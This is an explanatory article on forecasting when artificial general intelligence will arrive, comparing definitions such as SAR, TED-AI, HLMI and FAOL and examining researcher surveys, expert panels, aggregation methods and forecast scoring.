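# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: staged models, expert surveys and dated predictions

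## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for its arrival. Some forecasters poll AI researchers, some extend trends in computing power, some model progress stage by stage, and some simply name a year. Their dates run from 2027 into the next century. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but some arises because forecasters give similar names to different events.

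Two forecasts from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected AGI in 2050. The experts answered in April and May as members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys regularly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

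Comparing the two forecasts requires identifying the event, probability, date and conditions in each. LEAP gives a 50% probability that AGI, under the panel's own definition, will arrive by 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100 at all. The median expert considers that condition 80% likely. The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a SAR, which is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It considers this "likely" by the end of 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much.

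Both forecasts could therefore come true, with an AI taking over AI research in 2027 and a commercial product doing nearly everyone's desk work in 2050. But Lifland and colleagues expect a much shorter gap. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, while LEAP's median expert doesn't reach 25% for a roughly comparable event until 2039. The forecasts are closer when compared on similar events, but they still disagree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is common across the field, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

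### The event

Besides LEAP's AGI and the SAR, forecasts often use three targets. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers about two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The third is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the AI Futures Project usually means by "AGI". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines TED-AI by comparison with top human experts.

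| Target | Work it covers | Standard of performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | AI research | A company prefers it to the best human researchers without AI | No limit stated |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times human labour |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts | No limit stated |
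| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

HLMI and FAOL require the most, because they include physical work and the machines must also be cheaper than people. (Both exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.) One of the narrower tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues was installing the electrical wiring in a new house. A TED-AI could design the wiring and pass every written exam an electrician takes, but HLMI would still not have arrived if no robot could pull the cable through the walls for less than the electrician charges. For cognitive work alone, TED-AI requires the most skill. LEAP's AGI requires less, since it has to beat a very good professional and may fail at a tenth of the tasks, but it must also be on sale.

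On paper, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the researchers' combined forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out Sarma and colleagues' explanation that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption in the FAOL question despite this instruction, but they say they don't know what caused the gap.

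The RAND review contains a second slip of this kind in its methods chapter, which describes the survey's HLMI question as whether machines can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. That much weaker wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. According to the review, language models drafted most of its prose and people then checked it, so its definitions are worth checking against the originals.

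### Capability, deployment and effect on society

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues make a more useful distinction between three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. A SAR or a TED-AI is defined by capability, so it belongs to the first stage. LEAP's AGI must be commercially available, which puts it at the start of the second. "Transformative AI", another common target, belongs to the third, since it is usually defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

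HLMI and FAOL come even before a capability first exists, since they require only that suitable machines could be built. For the narrower tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chooses to.

In the RAND review's example, an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major labour effect until 2045. Both forecasts could be right. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory has a system that can do most office work. Over the following years firms reorganise around it, regulators decide who is liable for its mistakes, and some customers refuse it. Employment statistics first move sharply in 2046.

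The evidence on whether a fifteen-year lag is plausible is mixed. Historical work cited by Sarma and colleagues found that productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to electrify. But they also note that AI could spread faster, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI could help deploy itself.

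Many forecasters hold both beliefs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. They told respondents that the scenarios concerned what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected only a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would produce anyway.

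Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected that share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the drop to AI. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less of it was about how fast AI would progress. These forecasts are opinions about a lag that nobody has yet observed, but they do show that knowing when AGI will arrive would help rather little in predicting what happens to jobs.

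Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds an endpoint that fits none of RAND's stages, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before any effect on employment.

### Probability, date and conditions

A forecast given as a single year usually summarizes a curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The median is the year the curve reaches 50%. A 10–90% range runs from the year it reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%, so the forecaster puts an 80% chance on the event falling inside that range. The lower end often matters more to someone making plans. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

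The mode, the single most likely year, is different from the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many readers took the year in the title for a median. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and each later year a little less, has a mode of 2027 and a median several years after it.

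Forecasts from a group add a further complication, because the method of combining them can change the date. LEAP's 2050 is the middle expert's answer. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. If three forecasters have medians of 2030, 2035 and 2150, the middle answer is 2035. The averaged curve crosses 50% later, when the first two forecasters' probabilities average about 75% and the third's is still near zero, since (0.75 + 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

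The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. The unconditional probability of AGI is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, where the conditional curve reaches 75%. The unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The HLMI question assumed instead that science continues without major disruption, an assumption the FAOL question did not include.

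Forecasters do not always know which conditions their predictions assume. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that its forecasters had never been clear about whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nothing held AI development back. Their published notes implied the first, but some of them had been assuming the second. They have now settled on the second, so their dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

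This matters to anyone who reads "2027" as an unconditional prediction. A forecaster might give a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. Accounting for a possible slowdown changes the forecast from likely to unlikely, even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

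### Resolution and scoring

A forecast's resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether the predicted event has happened. For LEAP's AGI question, the outcome depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. This avoids a long argument over tests, but it means the experts were partly forecasting their colleagues' opinions.

In an earlier wave, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, but its report presented the answers as probabilities. The average expert thought that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" description, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording after a critique that appears with *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

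Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses concrete criteria instead. Sarma and colleagues argue that criteria narrow enough to check are easier to meet, which would make the forecast dates earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons to think the dates could be either too late or too early. Metaculus's criteria for AGI include general robotic abilities, so an AI that could do any remote job might fail them. But an AI that couldn't do most remote jobs might pass, because the criteria don't cover long projects or new scientific ideas.

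The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the question has resolved. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

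Whether a SAR arrives by the end of 2027 will be an early test of these forecasts. Mowshowitz puts the probability at under 50%, "but not so far under", and the AI Futures Project calls it "likely". If those mean 40% and 60%, the arrival of a SAR by then would give Mowshowitz a Brier score of 0.36 and the project 0.16, where lower is better. If no SAR arrived, the two scores would be swapped. A substantial deliberate slowdown would void the project's forecast, so it could not be scored.

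One result like that is little evidence of who forecasts well. Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, takes many questions. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. If only 60% of them would happen in the long run, it takes roughly a hundred independent questions to distinguish the difference from chance. AGI will arrive at most once, so any record of calibration has to come from other questions, such as when AI will reach some lesser milestone, and it is uncertain how well skill at those carries over to forecasting AGI.

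### The methods

Methods of forecasting AGI differ in which parts of a forecast they supply and where the numbers come from. Surveys of AI researchers collect dates or probabilities from people who know the technology but may have no practice at forecasting. Expert panels and prediction platforms repeatedly question specialists, superforecasters or anyone who wants to take part, which shows how forecasts change over time. Trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity, such as the computing power used for training or the length of the tasks that AI completes, to a level that the forecaster equates with AGI. Prominent individuals also predict a year for AGI, often without giving a probability or defining the term.

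Staged models divide the path to AGI into levels, milestones or steps, and they come in three kinds. Capability scales, such as Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, sort systems by what they can do and give no dates. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a percentage score that serves a similar purpose. Stage simulations, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute a date for each milestone from estimated rates of progress, including how much AI speeds up AI research. Chains of steps list what has to happen before AGI, then multiply the probabilities of the steps or add up the time each will take.

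## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have been polling one another about human-level AI for more than fifty years. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the figures from his graph: 0% at five years, 1% at ten, 17% at twenty, 19% at fifty and 25% at more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, so they don't give a usable median. But they do show that 17% of respondents (if the figures are running totals) or 18% (if they are separate shares) expected human-level machines within twenty years, by the early 1990s.

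Several later polls surveyed conference attendees, and the answers varied a good deal between conferences. In 2006 the organisers of a meeting to mark fifty years of AI research asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do Nobel-level research by 2045.

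Müller and Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
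| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies, and they were the group most committed to the idea that AGI is a sensible goal. This helps explain why the overall median is 2040 when the other three groups' medians fall between 2048 and 2050. But the philosophers, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as often critical of claims about easy progress, had a median only eight years later than that of the AGI attendees. The groups are small, but these results suggest that respondents' general attitude to AGI affected their forecasts less than one might expect.

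The choice of average mattered more. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. They could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both averages. Seven people ticked it for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance, so the reported 90% median of 2075 covers only the other 142. Counting "never" as later than any date would move that median past 2075, to a year that about 60% of the dated answers precede.

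### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of researcher surveys. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions hardly changed between 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the answers are easier to compare than those of the earlier polls. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 738 replied, or 17% of those invited. In October 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people replied, or 15%.

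Grace and colleagues, like Müller and Bostrom, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but their definition is much harder to meet because it covers every task, not just most jobs. The move from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061 in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL | Years away |
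|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Müller and Bostrom mention an old complaint that AI predictions cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. The HLMI forecasts don't fit this pattern well. They ranged from 45 to 24 years ahead, and the forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so it was fewer years away in 2022.

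The forecast date then moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months. The wider pool of respondents doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 58% of the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. The change is also unlikely to be noise, since Grace and colleagues found a significant difference (*p* = 0.0001) among people who gave years for fixed probabilities. The obvious explanation is that researchers revised their opinions after OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys.

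It is less clear which beliefs respondents revised. The surveys also included specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved earlier by an average of one year. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 13 years, and the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 48. But the time remaining shrank by roughly a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. That would fit a general belief that everything is going faster better than news about a particular obstacle.

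The surveyors compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Respondents now expected 15 of the tasks later than the 2016 respondents had, but they expected HLMI sooner, even though HLMI includes all of these tasks.

Survey respondents also estimated what would follow HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75% in answer to a similar question. In simulations where AI soon speeds up its own development, this further progress comes much faster, so the surveys and simulations differ on both when AI will be able to do research and what happens afterward.

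AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 took part and that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The 2023 respondents had given 2050 for the same task, 27 years away. The forecast date for this task was therefore no earlier after another year of progress, though in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

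### How the answers become a date

The year 2047 in the AI Impacts surveys comes from a four-step calculation, so no respondent had to name it, and perhaps very few did.

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years each will take. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that the event will have happened by then.
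2. For each respondent, the surveyors fit a gamma curve to the three points. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches, so it can pass close to three points but usually not exactly through all of them.
3. For every future year, they average the heights of all the curves, giving the two versions of the question equal weight.
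4. They read off the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers answer the fixed-probability version. Researcher A expects AGI soon, and B and C expect it much later.

| Researcher | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Probability after 32.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 23 | 97% |
| B | 16 | 50 | 116 | 30% |
| C | 19 | 60 | 139 | 23% |

One gamma shape fits all three sets of answers to within a year. Its formula is *F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*) × exp(−*t*/*s*), where *t* is the number of years from now and *s* is the stretch. This curve reaches 50% when *t* is about 1.68 × *s*, so *s* is about 6 for A, 30 for B and 36 for C. The last column of the table gives the value of each formula at *t* = 32.5. These values are 97%, 30% and 23%, which average 50%, so the group's forecast is 32.5 years.

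The median of the three researchers' medians is 50 years. In a 2023 survey, that method would give 2073, while averaging the curves from the same answers would give 2055 or 2056. The averaged curve gives an earlier date here because A is nearly certain that AGI will have arrived by then, which accounts for most of the 50% average. Averaging can also make the date later, as in the earlier example with one extremely late median.

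None of the three puts the chance of AGI within 32.5 years at 50%. A thinks AGI will almost certainly have arrived by then, while B and C think it probably won't have. The averaged curve mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and a reader can't separate the two from the curve alone. The published chart for 2023 shows a narrower confidence band than the one for 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this is because more people responded, and that their predictions had not converged. Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. When the 2023 survey asked 671 of them how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% answered "a lot".

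Adamczewski singled out two steps for reanalysis, fitting the curves and combining them, and both have reasonable alternatives. One could combine the curves by taking the middle one in each year instead of the average, which in the example means following B and getting 50 years. One could also fit a curve that levels off below 100%. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it treats the arrival of HLMI as certain in the end, even for a respondent who thinks there is a real chance that it will never arrive. The reanalysis didn't collect any new opinions, so it can't show whether researchers are right, but it does make 2047 look more like one of several defensible summaries than a measurement. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the post announcing the work, points readers to open-source code for trying other choices on the same data.

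### The effect of wording

The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to a version of the HLMI question with either fixed probabilities or fixed years. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years, or about 2040, while those given fixed years put it at 34 years, or about 2057, even though both versions ask for points on the same curve. The headline date of 2047 lies between these two answers. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they use both.

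In 2023, the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level was 2047 when the question asked about all tasks (HLMI) and 2116 when it asked about all occupations (FAOL), a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it isn't limited to one sample.

Grace and colleagues suggest several causes for the later FAOL dates, besides the possibility that some respondents thought about adoption despite the instructions. The questions leading up to FAOL asked about four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

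The jobs that people named count somewhat against that last idea. Many AI researchers seem to have expected the last jobs to be similar to their own. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management and the arts came next, and construction and repair work didn't make the top five.

The HLMI and FAOL forecasts can't both be right if the two wordings describe nearly the same event. Another survey question provides some evidence about which is closer. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field covered a quarter of the distance in that time, the remaining three quarters will take another fifteen years at the same speed.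 The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them. But the calculation also ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had sped up, so the projection may be too long.

Another, more mundane reason to distrust the 2116 date is that it relies partly on extrapolation. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than fifty years ahead. If a respondent gives FAOL a 30% chance within fifty years, the survey doesn't record when that person's probability would reach 50%, so the date comes from the gamma curve. Later headline years therefore depend more on the surveyors' choice of curve and less on what respondents believe.

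### Who answers

A voluntary survey may miss people who think the subject is silly or who are too busy building AI to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports, for example, that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023. He read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually exist.

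Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of self-selection. They paid participants and limited what the invitation revealed about the topic. They also compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts for the question can't have made up much of the sample. And 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, which suggests that few people shared Dietterich's reaction strongly enough to quit halfway.

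These are good answers to the charge that the survey attracted mainly believers, but they don't fully answer Dietterich, who objected to the questions about AI's effects. The analysis of dates builds in a similar assumption, because every gamma curve gives HLMI a 100% chance of arriving eventually. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, let respondents answer "never".

Inviting people by their publications also leaves out anyone who hasn't published recently, including lab employees whose work stays secret. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found that the interviewees disagreed about timelines and that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier labs. This suggests that a survey with more lab staff would find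 less scepticism of explosive growth, but 25 interviews are too few to estimate how much less.

### Non-response

In 2023, 85% of the people invited did not answer the survey. If half of the respondents expect HLMI before a certain year, the share of everyone invited who expect it before then could in principle be anywhere from 7.5%, if all the non-respondents expect it later, to 92.5%, if they all expect it sooner.

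The surveyors say a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for invitation lists of over 20,000 people, like theirs, was about 10%. This shows that the survey was competently run, but not that the 85% who didn't respond agree with those who did.

The better evidence on sampling bias comes from characteristics that the surveyors could observe. The largest difference they report for HLMI is that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others did. If the sample had ten percentage points too few of these respondents, correcting for that would move the date by roughly a year. An imbalance of this kind would therefore shift the forecast far less than a change of wording does. Bias could still come from something that nobody measured,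 such as how seriously a person takes the question.

### Skill at forecasting

AI researchers know how the technology works, but their jobs seldom require them to predict dates and check the results. Grace and colleagues accept this objection almost entirely. They note that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly, that their respondents disagree too much for most of them to be close to the truth, and that answers change with the wording of the questions, which is further evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. But they argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be a good one, and that people familiar with the field are among the best placed to make educated guesses. They recommend using the surveys alongside other methods.

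The first part of that defence applies only to errors that point in different directions. Averaging can cancel a guess that is ten years too early against one that is ten years too late, but it doesn't remove an error that most people share. Each version of the HLMI question went to a random half of the sample, so the 17-year gap between the resulting dates must come almost entirely from the wording, and it remains after averaging more than 1,700 answers. A survey of 20,000 people would estimate both dates more precisely but wouldn't narrow the gap.

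When researchers answer the same questions in different years, any effect of the wording should be present each time, so a change such as the thirteen-year drop in 2023 is fairly good evidence that opinion in the field has moved. The forecast dates themselves deserve much less trust. An expert panel such as LEAP, which puts its questions to both specialists and superforecasters, can at least test whether practice at forecasting changes the answer.

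### Surveys that give no date

Several recent surveys of AI researchers have asked about topics other than timing. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers for what they revealed about researchers' perceptions, not for their "predictive power". Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That opinion bears on dates only indirectly, by casting a little more doubt on the common forecasting assumption that nobody will slow AI down.

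In March 2025 the AAAI, one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey did not give a date for AGI, but people often cite it as if it did. Sceptics of short timelines have taken the result to mean that most experts think AGI is far off.

But the question was about whether scaling alone would produce AGI, so a sceptical answer doesn't imply a late forecast. A researcher who expects AGI in 2032, once somebody finds a way for models to keep learning after training, would answer "very unlikely". A colleague who expects bigger models to get there by 2060 would answer "likely".

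It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building software around them so they can act as agents. A respondent who took "scaling" to mean only the first could dismiss it and still expect much from the other three.

Müller and Bostrom's survey asked respondents when human-level AI would arrive and which approaches, from a list, might contribute most to it. Cognitive science came first with 48%, artificial neural networks got 40%, and 18% said that no method would ever contribute. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between respondents' choices and the years they gave.

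## Expert panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023 had not answered the one in 2022, so when the HLMI forecast moved thirteen years earlier, nobody could tell how many individuals had changed their minds. A panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. It also records each panelist's forecasts, so researchers can later check who forecast well.

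The Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, LEAP, in 2025 as a three-year project, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys about what AI will be able to do, who will adopt it and what effects it will have. LEAP's experts are a broader group than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

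The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. Panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, so it could track changes in individual forecasts as well as in the averages. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

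No such comparison exists yet for AGI, because the institute did not ask for an AGI date until the eighth wave. The ninth wave, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and cybercrime, and the tenth covered health and wealth, so the panel's latest AGI forecast is still the one from spring 2026.

### What the 2050 date means

The median expert in LEAP put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

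Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the experts' conditional figure is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives mid-2057.

That date is only a rough guide, as an invented panel of three shows:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Year the overall chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
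| A | 95% | 2050 | Soon after 2050 |
| B | 80% | 2070 | Some years after 2070 |
| C | 40% | 2035 | Not before 2100 |

The median answers are 80% and 2050, the same as in LEAP, and combining them would again give about 2057. But the median of the panelists' own overall dates is in the 2070s. Other sets of answers would put that median before 2057. The institute could settle this by calculating each panelist's overall date first and then taking the median.

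The definition is also slightly inconsistent. The question uses a 90th-percentile professional as the standard, but a footnote to the institute's summary describes AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That standard is higher, so a reader who relies on the footnote will think the panel expects more of AI by 2050 than it does.

Only three years separate the superforecasters' forecast from the experts', so practice at forecasting seems to make little difference. This agreement is weaker evidence for the forecasts than it seems, because the two groups could easily share an error about the next twenty-five years. Todd also found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months by more than AI experts had.

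### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's AGI question is about the panel's future verdict, as was its first-wave question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In that earlier question, the predicted share of the panel that would choose rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through why it matters. The report had run together three questions that have different answers even for one person with consistent beliefs. Here is an example close to titotal's, for someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely:

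| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

The second answer assumes a 90% chance that the panel picks "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that it mistakenly does so if not. That gives 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. The third assumes that 86% of panelists choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% do if it isn't, for a weighted average of 35%. The average is the best answer because the institute scores answers by squared error. If it used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case.

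Running the third calculation backwards shows how much the question's wording could matter. If a panelist made these assumptions and answered 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress would be (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.86 − 0.20), or about 5%. If the panelist misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, that chance would be 23%. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects many others did too, because the question was three and a half pages long.

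The institute corrected its text but defended the format, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people in 2030 disagree about whether it happened, and that a stubborn panelist can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but replied that a panelist who expects rapid progress and one who thinks the panel votes at random could give the same answer. titotal proposed asking panelists directly what they believe, and then asking what they expect the panel to say. Ezra Karger of the institute also pointed out that several other pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, which titotal conceded.

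Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was far too fast. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Respondents could not choose "none of these", though they only had to pick the closest match. On research, the scenario now looks slow, if anything, because it had AI rarely solving difficult problems in 2030, whereas AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

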